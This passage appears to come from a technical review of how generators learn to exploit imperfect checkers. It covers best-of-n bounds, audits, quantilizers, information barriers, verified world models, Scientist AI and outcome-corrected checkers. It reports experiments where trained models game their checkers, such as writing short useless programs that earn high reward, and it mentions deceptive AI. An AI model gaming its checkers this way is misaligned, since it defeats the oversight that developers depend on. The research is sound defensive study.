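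Outside that case, sampling remains a problem for both divergences. Suppose training raises an exploit from 1 in 1,000,000 answers to 1 in 1,000. This adds about 0.006 nats to the KL divergence, which a developer would hardly notice. It also adds 1 to the $\chi^2$ divergence, which should be obvious. But a sample of 300 answers has a 74% chance of containing no exploit, and then neither estimate reflects the increase.

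A developer who already has an example of the exploit can avoid sampling by computing its probability under both models. If the trained model is 10,000 times more likely to write that text, one draw from it is about as likely to produce the text as 10,000 draws from the model before training. The ratio for one text can mislead, though, because the same exploit may have thousands of wordings, and training may have raised the probability of others more.

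### The exploit rate of single samples

To compute the bound on best-of-n, a developer needs to estimate only $p$, the probability that one draw from the current generator is an exploit. They can do this by drawing one answer for each of many prompts and judging the answers with a better checker, such as a panel of experts or a slow but exact test. The estimate requires no old checkpoint and reflects optimization from every source, whether training, tuning or pretraining data.

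To keep the risk of a best-of-100 search under 1%, $p$ must be at most 1 in 10,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 answers without an exploit, and a search with ten times as many draws needs ten times as many such answers. The estimate misses any exploit that also fools the better checker, and it holds only for prompts like those in the sample.

Li and colleagues prove that exact reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leaves the share of exploits among accepted answers unchanged on each problem, but the share across all problems can still change a lot. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard problem, the generator produces an exploit in 1% of attempts at each, and about 9% of all accepted answers are exploits at first. If training continues until every answer passes, the overall share rises to 48% without changing on either problem, because accepted answers become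 much more common on the hard problem, where most of them are exploits.

Comparing the shares problem by problem would show that the generator had not learned a new trick, and that removing the hard problem from training could help. An auditor who saw only the combined figures might conclude that it had learned one. The cause makes no difference to a later search, because either way the chance that a single draw is an exploit has risen from 1% to 48%.

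### Information about the checker's errors

A third approach measures how much the system's choice depends on the checker's mistakes. Russo and Zou (2015) developed it in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* for analysts who look through a dataset and report the most striking result. It applies equally to a search that returns the candidate with the best score.

Suppose the checker scores candidate $i$ with an error $e_i$. The error averages zero over the versions of the checker that the developer might have ended up with, for example with other raters or another random seed. Its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $T$ be the chosen candidate. The *mutual information* $I$ between the choice and the errors measures how much the choice reveals about them. It is the average divergence between the distribution of the errors given the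 choice and their ordinary distribution:

$$I = \sum_i P(T=i)\, D_{KL}\big(e \mid T=i \,\big\|\, e\big) \;\ge\; \sum_i P(T=i)\, D_{KL}\big(e_i \mid T=i \,\big\|\, e_i\big)$$

The inequality holds because looking at one error instead of all of them can only lose information. Now let $\Delta_i$ be the average error of candidate $i$ in the cases where the search picks it. The inequality behind the earlier bound for KL budgets gives, for any $t$,

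$$D_{KL}\big(e_i \mid T=i \,\big\|\, e_i\big) \ge t\Delta_i - \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is largest at $t = \Delta_i/\sigma^2$, where it equals $\Delta_i^2/2\sigma^2$. So the average of $\Delta_T^2$ is at most $2\sigma^2 I$. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[e_T] \le \sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

This explains why counting works for fixed candidates. A choice among $n$ options can contain at most $\log n$ nats of information about anything, so the expected error is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, which matches the earlier formula for the optimizer's curse. Picking at random from the top $m_0$ of $m$ equally good candidates with independent Gaussian errors, as a quantilizer does, reduces the information to $\log(m/m_0)$. The information is also lower when one candidate is clearly the best, because the search then picks it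 almost regardless of the errors. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, Russo and Zou found that the bias shrank as the best candidate's lead grew.

The argument breaks down once the candidates themselves depend on the errors. If $G$ is the generator and $Y$ the answer that the search returns, the chain rule for information gives

$$I(Y; e) \le I(G; e) + \log n$$

The first term is zero if nobody used the checker to build the generator. Otherwise it can be large, and limiting the number of final draws does not reduce it. For example, suppose a developer scores 1,000,000 equally good candidates with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, and builds a generator that always outputs the highest-scoring one. One draw from this generator has an expected error of about $4.9\sigma$, even though $\log n$ is zero for a single draw.

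### Could anyone measure that information?

The direct way to estimate $I(G; e)$ is to repeat the whole process. To estimate the information used by a method that picks variables for a regression, Russo and Zou reran it on many resampled datasets. For a generator, this would mean building many versions of the checker and training a new generator against each.

McAllester and Stratos proved that no estimate from $N$ samples can be a reliable lower bound for every distribution and also usually exceed $2\log N + 5$ nats. Even fifty complete training runs could therefore certify at most about 12.8 nats, however much information the generators had absorbed. McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator that gives realistic values, but it comes without a guarantee, and a safety argument needs proof that the information is small.

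The available upper bounds are weak for trained models. Russo and Zou show that the information an analyst gains over a series of questions is the sum of what each answer provides. A pass/fail verdict provides at most $\log 2$ nats, so a training run with a million verdicts could provide up to 693,000 nats. The bound on the expected error is then more than $1{,}000\sigma$, too large to be useful.

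*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* shows that the shorter the description of an analyst's result, the less the result can reveal about the data. A prompt of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains at most 368 nats of information. If a developer chose the prompt by its score on 10,000 independent pass/fail cases, luck can explain at most about 14 percentage points of that score on average. A description of a neural network's weights is far too long to give a useful limit of this kind.

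Adding noise to the scores reduces the information in each answer. In Russo and Zou's model, an analyst who asks $k$ adaptive questions about $n$ data points can have an average error that grows like $\sigma\sqrt{k/n}$. With suitable noise, the error grows only like $\sigma k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 questions about 10,000 points, these formulas give $\sigma$ without the noise and $0.1\sigma$ with it, ignoring constant factors.

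A choice can also contain a lot of information about the scores without being biased. Russo and Zou describe a choice among all the candidates but one, based entirely on the excluded candidate's score. This causes no bias because the other scores are independent of the excluded one.

More seriously, the bound leaves out errors common to every version of the checker. If all groups of raters overrate confident answers, the error on those answers doesn't average to zero, and a generator can exploit it even when $I = 0$. So the theory explains why counting search steps fails for trained generators, but it doesn't give developers a practical way to measure the optimization a generator already carries.

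### The pressure ratio

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, propose a score that is much easier to compute. In their experiments, a language model designs machine learning pipelines and gives reasons for its choices, such as the claim that a certain feature matters. A checker tests each claim by contradicting it, for example by removing the feature and retraining. The score is roughly the average fall in accuracy over the claims. The search then optimizes accuracy plus $\lambda$ times this score.

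The *pressure ratio* compares the checker's contribution with the normal variation in accuracy during the search:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{average of } \lambda_t \times \text{checker's score}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy}}$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the weight at step $t$. If $\rho$ is far below 1, the checker has hardly influenced the search, so a lack of exploits is no evidence that it can withstand optimization.

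In Lee and colleagues' earlier setup, the ratio was only 0.007 to 0.089 across six tasks. One reason was a rule that reduced the checker's weight when accuracy was low. On a credit-scoring task, the average weight was 0.030, about a third of the 0.088 expected from the settings. When they removed the rule and raised the weight, the ratio reached 41.7 on one task and 63.7 on another.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether stronger pressure would lead the agent to an easy exploit, making a few safe claims instead of many informative ones. It didn't, even at the highest pressure. When they told the agent how the scoring worked and asked for fewer claims, it made 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six tasks. So the agent could use the exploit but hadn't found it. They attribute this largely to the experiment's design, since the searches were short and the feedback never mentioned the number of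 claims.

The ratio can mislead in both directions:

- **It misses some influence.** In the earlier setup, the checker also helped to choose the final pipeline among those with similar accuracy, which the ratio leaves out. And because it is an average over time, it can't distinguish strong pressure in a few steps from weak pressure throughout.
- **It can exaggerate.** If accuracy barely varies, the denominator is small and the ratio gets large. This contributed to the figure of 63.7.

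Lee and colleagues therefore also counted how often the checker's score changed which pipeline the search would report. It did so in 78% of runs at the second-highest weight and 72% at the highest, although the highest weight had the higher pressure ratio on every task.

The ratio's main drawback for a trained generator is that it describes only the current search. If developers trained a generator on a checker for months and then searched without using that checker's score, $\rho$ would be zero. The ratio would have to include the training, but no natural denominator covers both training and search.

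### Letting the agent test its claims first

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues let the agent query the environment before it submitted a pipeline. At each step, it could run up to four tests of the effect of dropping a feature, and it ran 3.1 to 3.9 on average. A count of submitted pipelines would not include these tests.

On four of the six tasks, agents with this access made fewer claims, and a larger share of their tested claims passed, as expected if they were filtering out claims that would fail. But most of the changes were no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same configuration. The exceptions were a drop from 25.6 to 14.8 claims on one task and a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 50% on the credit task.

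The explanations seemed to get worse on held-out data even where more claims passed. On the credit task, the held-out score fell from 0.034 to 0.016. It fell by about half or more on two other tasks, though those results varied widely between runs.

Part of the decline may come from the scoring method, which caps the measured effects for pipelines with at most ten features. On the credit task, the cap applied to every winning pipeline from agents with access and to none from agents without it. On a second task, it applied to two of the three winners. The third task had no such problem, but its uncertainty ranges overlapped. The experiment therefore suggests that private queries allow extra optimization, but it doesn't establish how much.

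### When a better generator makes the checker look worse

To find out whether a generator has learned to exploit a checker, developers may test the checker on the generator's latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* how such an *on-policy audit* can go wrong even when the checker is perfect.

Suppose an answer succeeds only if it meets two requirements, F and M, and that a checker is supposed to judge F alone. The audit measures its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. Some failures violate F, and the checker should rank those low. Others meet F and fail only because of M, which the checker was never meant to detect. If $q$ is the share of failures that meet F, then

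$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $A_{\text{own}}$ is the AUC against failures that violate F, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUC against failures that meet F. A perfect checker of F has $A_{\text{own}} = 1$ and $A_{\text{cross}} = 0.5$, so its overall AUC is $1 - q/2$. As the generator gets better at F, more of its remaining failures come from M, and the checker's AUC falls toward chance.

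Cieślak and Łubiński observed this in a simplified engine-design task, where F was whether a design is feasible. Training raised the share of feasible designs from 26% to 87% and the share of fully successful ones from 2.6% to 9.5%. The feasibility checker's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and the AUC of an exact feasibility test fell similarly, from 0.83 to 0.52. Yet in a larger matched set of designs from trained generators, the checker still separated feasible from infeasible designs with an AUC of at least 0.94.

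A developer who uses this audit to choose a checker can choose a worse one. In the matched designs, 97% of one trained generator's failures were feasible. The learned checker scored 0.532 on the audit, above the exact test's 0.515, because it had picked up a little information about M.

Retraining the checker in response can make it worse at recognizing violations. In a second task, the generator designed heart-signal analysis programs, and F was a set of limits on delay, computing cycles and memory. The original checker recognized violations perfectly. Cieślak and Łubiński retrained it on a trained generator's outputs, labelled by overall success. Its AUC for violations in the untrained generator's outputs then fell by 0.09 to 0.12 for neural networks and by 0.43 to 0.48 for decision-tree checkers. Using correct labels for F didn't fully solve the problem, because too few violations were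 left to learn from. In one of four settings, the AUC still fell by 0.235.

Keeping the old failures fixed the problem. When Cieślak and Łubiński used correct labels and mixed in an equal number of candidates from the untrained generator, the AUC stayed at 1.000 in all four settings. The same stored failures can go into the audit set, which takes much less labelling than looking for new ones. If 97% of a generator's failures meet F, finding 100 that violate it means labelling about 3,300 failures. The checkers in these retraining experiments were small, so the size of the damage may differ for a large language model.

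Stored failures can't show whether the generator has found new ways to fool the checker. A falling AUC can also mean that the generator really is exploiting the checker. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's controls, a generator with no bounds on its designs learned to produce designs with an average predicted feasibility of 0.9999, though only 1.8% of them were feasible. Telling the two cases apart requires both the stored failures, to test whether the checker still detects violations of F, and a fresh sample of high-scoring outputs checked directly for F.

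## Ways to keep generator and checker apart

Audits can reveal that a generator has learned to exploit its checker, but developers would rather prevent this. Most proposed methods either limit what the generator can learn about the checker or try to make that knowledge useless.

### Generators that only imitate

A generator that only imitates has never received a score from the checker, so a developer who knows how often its outputs do harm can apply the quantilizer's bound. Picking from the top fraction $q$ of outputs then multiplies the expected harm that the checker misses by at most $1/q$. Human demonstrations would be the cleanest base distribution, but few tasks have enough of them, so most versions of this approach use a pretrained language model.

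The online post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a developer who prompts a model to continue a text in which a good person explains how they will carry out a task, then samples several continuations and keeps the best. With one sample, the system is about as useful and as safe as a random well-meaning person, who is unlikely to take over the world but also unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Drawing more samples, or asking for an extremely capable person, makes better answers more likely but also moves the system away from behaviour that people had reason to trust. An imitated biologist might invent something with unforeseen harms, and a large enough sample might include text by a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generative model to the extent that it is more powerful.

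The trade can still be worthwhile even though the ceiling rises by the same factor for good and bad outcomes. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 human plans is a breakthrough and 1 in 1,000,000 is a disaster, and that the checker ranks both above everything else. A quantilizer that picks from the top thousandth returns a breakthrough 99.9% of the time and a disaster 0.1% of the time. If breakthroughs were as rare as disasters, no choice of $q$ could make breakthroughs common without making disasters equally common. The post's argument is therefore strongest for tasks that humans almost never manage, which are the ones people most want advanced AI to do.

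One commenter objected that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, and that harmful behaviour already in the training data matters more than the effect of filtering. The commenter also suggested training a student model on the filtered outputs, because picking from the top thousandth takes about 1,000 draws per answer. But the student's weights would encode the selection, and any search that started from the student would need a new bound.

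Another commenter proposed repeatedly training the model on its own outputs and always asking for merely good work, while the standard for good work gradually rises. This is filtered self-training, so selection accumulates with each round. The post's author found it quite plausible that a gradual path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

A third objection was that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost has no upper limit. Strictly, the guarantee only needs the average cost under the base to be finite. But if most of that average comes from extremely rare catastrophes, nobody can estimate it from a sample, and the post's author doubted that useful limits exist.

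Imitation also doesn't guarantee a harmless base model. Bengio and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that people have goals and sometimes deceive, so a model that imitates them can do the same. Imitation doesn't limit a system to human ability either, because the model learns from almost everyone's writing, can use fast search tools, and can run as many cooperating copies. A pretrained model may also have read about the checker's flaws, as discussed earlier.

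### Barriers to information

Developers can instead train the generator for the task but limit the information it gets from the checker. In the strictest version, they use the checker only in the final search, never in training. The generator then has to learn from some other signal, and the method works only to the extent that this signal's errors differ from the checker's.

A weaker barrier allows a few answers. Suppose the developers receive $b$ pass/fail verdicts in total while they build the generator. Imagine a second team that does exactly the same things but gets coin flips instead of verdicts. With probability $2^{-b}$, all the flips match the real verdicts, and the second team ends up with the same generator. So if $p_{\text{blind}}$ is the second team's average exploit rate, the real rate satisfies

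$$p \le 2^b\, p_{\text{blind}}$$

This holds even if each query depends on the earlier answers. With a blind rate of 1 in 1,000,000, ten verdicts could raise the exploit rate to about 1 in 1,000, and a best-of-100 search could then return the exploit in up to 10% of cases. With twenty verdicts, the bound no longer rules out any exploit rate.

Releasing less information per query helps. If a rule reports only whether a new version beats the previous best, and stops after three improvements, 100 queries can produce about 167,000 patterns of answers. That is about 17 bits, compared with 100 bits for 100 separate verdicts. Real developers probably learn much less about exploits than the bound allows, since most verdicts are unrelated to exploits. But reinforcement learning uses far more than twenty verdicts, so a developer who wants this guarantee can't use the checker for ordinary training.

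Restarting from the base model in each round of training removes the selection that earlier rounds stored in the weights. In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, this was the most reliable way to use an improved checker, though it lost the progress from earlier rounds. Some selection still carries over if developers reuse prompts, settings or training examples that they chose using the old scores.

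Logs let an auditor work out how much information passed between the generator and the checker, though they don't block any of it. A useful log must include the versions that developers discarded as well as the ones they kept. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), a plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes software that would make this easier. It would store programs, specifications and proofs in a shared database that keeps failed attempts as well as successful ones. The software is meant to let many AI agents work in parallel, but an auditor could also use the database to count the attempts behind a result.

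### Why the separation can't be complete

A planner that knows nothing about the simulator's world is useless. It has to know where the walls are, and so does the simulator, so the two will agree about most things however carefully developers separate them. The aim is therefore to let the generator learn the facts without learning where the checker gets them wrong. In the terms of information theory, the generator $G$ and the checker $C$ may share information about the world $W$ but should share nothing beyond it:

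$$I(G; C \mid W) = 0$$

This protects against accidental errors, such as a misplaced wall in the simulator caused by a mislabelled image, but not against errors that follow from facts about the world. A generator that understands people well could work out, without receiving a score, that a reward model trained on human judgments probably favours confident answers.

How much the generator and checker have to share depends on the task. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. A checker for legal moves needs only the rules, and people can read all of them. A checker for plans that affect an economy needs a model of how people behave, and the generator needs much the same model.

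### Proofs relative to a world model

The guaranteed safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues puts no conditions on how developers build the system that proposes plans. If a verifier proves that a plan meets the specification in the world model, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system that proposed it. The guarantee also doesn't depend on how many plans the generator tried or whether it was trained against the verifier, because a sound verifier never accepts an invalid proof.

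Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. Developers can therefore leave the search to an AI system they don't trust.

As noted earlier, a plan with a valid proof can still cause harm if the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include the model's errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

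$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the world model's error rate per step is $\varepsilon$ = 0.1%, a 100-step plan has about a 90% chance of containing no errors. This calculation is correct if $\varepsilon$ covers every plan that the generator might propose. If developers measured $\varepsilon$ on ordinary plans, selection can make errors more common. A best-of-10 search that favours plans on which the model is wrong could raise the chance of an error from 10% to 63%, and a generator trained in the same world model could reach 63% with a single plan.

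The framework has several defences against this. The world model can describe a person's behaviour as a set of possibilities without predicting which one will occur, and the verifier must then prove safety for all of them. This leaves the generator no mistaken prediction to exploit, provided the set includes what the person actually does. The specification must also be possible to satisfy completely, so that the generator gains nothing by optimizing further once a plan passes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification may still have to be very accurate to withstand a strong optimizer. They also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup if observations contradict the world model.

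These defences block some useful work. The larger the set of possibilities, the more good plans fail because of some unlikely behaviour. They also have a limit that better engineering can't remove. According to a theorem in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a guard can block every forbidden output of a language model and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. For instance, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, so a guard that blocks every non-stopping program must also block some programs that do stop.

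### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build such a system. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), separates the roles of generator and checker but draws both from the same pretrained frontier model. One version would help write the world model, another would search for proofs, and a third would become the policy that acts. If pretraining gave all three the same error about power grids, the world model might contain it and the policy might rely on it. The main safeguard is that teams of people audit the world model before anyone treats it as true.

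The plan also deliberately trains the generator on the checker's feedback, which is the opposite of an information barrier. AI systems would revise their outputs until the checker accepted them, and the software would return counterexamples when a proof failed. Policy training could use these counterexamples as extra data and skip actions that the verifier would reject. This feedback does no harm where the verifier is sound, because learning to satisfy a sound verifier means learning to write valid proofs. But the policy also practises extensively in the world model, and some of the behaviour that succeeds there may depend on the model's mistakes.

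The programme has since dropped its planned machine learning work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models were likely to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA would instead expand its verification tools and release them openly, partly so that AI companies could train new models with them. Dalrymple argued that a trusted proof kernel, the small program that checks each proof, is much harder to exploit than a test suite because a proof has to cover every case. Future generators may therefore be trained extensively against these tools, which would make the quality of each specification more important.

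Ammann acknowledges this in the 2026 plan. AI can do the hard work of search while the checker "stays small and trusted", Ammann writes, but people then mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore funding ways for people to find hidden assumptions and edge cases in them. Ammann also lists as an open question how far the approach depends on the AI agents being aligned and reliable, even though nobody has to trust them blindly.

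The evidence so far comes mostly from software. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on systems that included a manned helicopter. Such software has fairly exact specifications, whereas a plan for a hospital or an electricity grid needs a model of the physical world. ARIA's web page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme reports that the agency cancelled the second phase of its work on such physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. The smaller first-phase projects are continuing, but a full test of the original design now looks further away.

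### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' proposal, *Scientist AI*, focuses on the checker's incentives. It would explain and predict the world but have no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) centers on a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The Predictor's training data, prior beliefs and class of models should fully determine its answers, so that the consequences of giving an answer don't influence it. A separate layer then decides whether to release an answer, withhold it or check it against a guardrail.

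The Predictor could also check other systems. *AI Safety* (2026) describes using the Predictor to estimate the benefits, harms and uncertainty of an important action before an AI agent takes it. The surrounding software allows the action only if the estimates meet preset thresholds. The paper combines this with independent verification.

If the Predictor works as intended, it has no preferred outcome that would give it a reason to approve a harmful action. Separating it from the agent therefore removes one danger of using a capable AI system as a checker. But the Predictor can still make mistakes, and if developers train the agent until its actions pass, the agent will learn to propose actions whose harm the Predictor underestimates.

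The 2025 proposal's partial answer is to track uncertainty and act conservatively when it is high. This requires good uncertainty estimates in exactly the unusual situations that an optimizer seeks out. The 2026 paper offers semi-formal arguments that the Predictor is accurate and safe. But the training statements must be put in context so that the Predictor can separate what is true from what somebody merely wrote, and the paper gives only requirements for this important step, not a finished algorithm.

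*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises another objection by asking why anyone with such a guardrail would still use the untrusted system.

### Checkers that learn from exploits

The opposite approach is to train the checker on the generator's output. Developers use the highest-scoring candidates, record what happens, and retrain the checker on the results. Each exploit that a search finds then becomes a training example of what the checker should reject.

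In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested this on short programs made from six arithmetic operations, such as adding one or squaring. A program's true score was the share of eight examples on which it gave the right output. The learned checker was trained on 1,000 scored programs per task. It predicted a program's score from how often each operation and pair of operations appeared, without running the program.

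A random program had an average true score of 0.079. When best-of-n used execution as its checker, the true score rose steadily to 0.831 at n = 2,048. With the learned checker, the true score peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.104 at n = 2,048, while the checker's score kept rising. Execution results can't differ from the true score here, because execution also defines it.

They then ran ten rounds of correction, each time drawing 512 programs, executing the 32 that the learned checker rated highest, and adding the results to its training data. The true score of the top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306. Without corrections, it fell to 0.125. The programs always came from the same random source, so the gain came entirely from the checker.

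A simple model of best-of-n shows what a better checker is worth. Let $G$ be a candidate's true quality and $P$ the checker's score, both Gaussian in standard units with correlation $\rho$. Then $G$ equals $\rho P$ plus a remainder that is independent of $P$. A search that looks only at $P$ leaves the remainder's average at zero, so the winner's expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{winner}}] = \rho\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le n} P_i\right]$$

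A checker with $\rho$ = 0.5 needs nearly 600 draws to match ten draws with a perfect one. But the model overestimates how well exploitable checkers perform. It predicts that more search always helps at least a little, which was false in the six-operation test. In a larger test, a checker with $\rho$ of about 0.5 averaged only about a third of the perfect checker's result at n = 4,096.

That larger test used ten operations and roughly 10 billion possible programs. Reddy and Karmakar set their predictions in advance, and some failed. The true score with the weak checker levelled off instead of collapsing, and with a stronger checker it was still rising at 4,096 draws. Corrections raised the true score from 0.180 to 0.312 with the weak checker and from 0.272 to 0.358 with the strong one. They also helped against a search procedure that detected each retraining and moved to programs unlike those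 already tested. A fixed checker still overrated that procedure's programs by about 0.26, while a corrected one overrated them by 0.04.

Reddy and Karmakar's experiment is the most relevant because its generator and checker learn from each other during training. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write Python programs, using GRPO for 400 steps. Four runs differed only in where the reward came from.

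| Source of the reward | Reward at the end | Best true score during training | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed learned checker | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.063 |
| Learned checker, updated with a language model's verdicts | 0.530 | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Learned checker, updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Test results alone | 0.460 | 0.687 | 0.460 |

The updates used 10% of the model's programs and took place every 25 steps. With the fixed checker, the model ended up writing very short, useless programs that scored well. Test results prevented most of this and worked better than verdicts from a language model, which were often wrong.

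However, the run trained only on test results also ended about a third below its best score, although its reward had no errors to exploit, so some of the decline in the other runs may have causes besides exploitation. These are also single runs with a deliberately simple checker. Reddy and Karmakar had hoped to use the checker's measured error to detect when the reward and the true score were diverging, but that error was almost unrelated to the size of the gap.

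Rescaling a checker's scores to be right on average doesn't change which candidate wins best-of-n, because best-of-n depends only on how the candidates rank. When Reddy and Karmakar rescaled a language model judge's scores this way, the average error shrank, but the judge overrated the worst exploits even more. A useful correction has to identify the features that distinguish an exploit from a good answer.

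This approach doesn't restore any of the bounds, but it can keep the exploit rate low in practice as long as corrections arrive faster than the generator finds new exploits. It also needs true outcomes, which are easy to get for a short program but slow to get for a drug trial. If a plan might cause a disaster, developers can't test it by carrying it out.

### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

If nobody can observe outcomes, a checker can at least give less credit to candidates unlike those it knows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, developed such a method for best-of-n. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network does this well for answers like those in its training data and badly for strange ones, so its error $\alpha(y)$ measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The search then picks the answer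 with the highest value of

$$\tilde{r}(y) - \lambda\,\alpha(y)$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The tests used a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 draws per question. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school math questions, so MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard test whether the penalty carries over to harder and different problems.

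| Method of selection at n = 512 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model's accuracy had peaked at 79.3% with fewer draws, so the penalty prevented the decline and improved on that peak. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

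On the two harder sets, the best method ignored the reward model's score and picked the most familiar-looking answer. This suggests the reward model was of little use there. Part of the gain may come from formatting, since familiar answers tend to end in the requested format.

Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear rewards and fairly strong assumptions. A more cautious method, from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the base distribution. It has stronger guarantees, but Yu and colleagues argue that it also holds back good answers that are only slightly unusual.

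The main weakness is that the small network learns what is ordinary from the generator's own answers. With an untrained generator, an exploit that appears once in 1,000,000 answers will almost certainly be missing from the network's training data and will probably get a large penalty. If earlier training has made the exploit half of the generator's output, it counts as ordinary and gets almost no penalty. An honest answer could then get a larger penalty because it has become rare. Developers could avoid this by training the network on answers from the untrained generator, but it would then also penalize whatever the generator had learned to do better.

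### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Main assumption | Guarantee | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilize an imitative generator | The base rarely does serious harm | Expected hidden cost at most $k/q$ | Three simple control tasks and games, with mixed results |
| Allow only $b$ bits of feedback | The count includes every use of the checker | Exploit rate at most $2^b$ times the blind rate | None of the studies described here |
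| Restart from the base each round | Nothing else carries over the old selection | Limits apply to one round instead of the product of all rounds | Small models with simulated judges |
| Prove plans safe in a world model | The world model and specification cover all relevant harms | Every accepted plan meets the specification in the model | Verified software, but little evidence for complex physical systems |
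| Scientist AI | The Predictor is accurate and its answers don't depend on their effects | Semi-formal arguments only | Part of the method is still unspecified |
| Correct the checker with outcomes | True outcomes are available and arrive soon enough | None | Short programs and single training runs |
| Penalize unfamiliar candidates | Exploits are rare among ordinary answers | Only in a simplified linear model | Best-of-512 with one small model |

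Some of these proposals conflict. Outcome corrections work best on the generator's own highest-scoring candidates, but if developers keep training the generator on the corrected scores, it learns about any remaining errors. They can avoid this by using the generator's outputs and their outcomes to improve the checker, then starting the next generator from the untrained base and giving it no scores until the final search. This would keep the base's exploit rate as the starting point for the bounds, but developers would give up the gains from training on the better checker.
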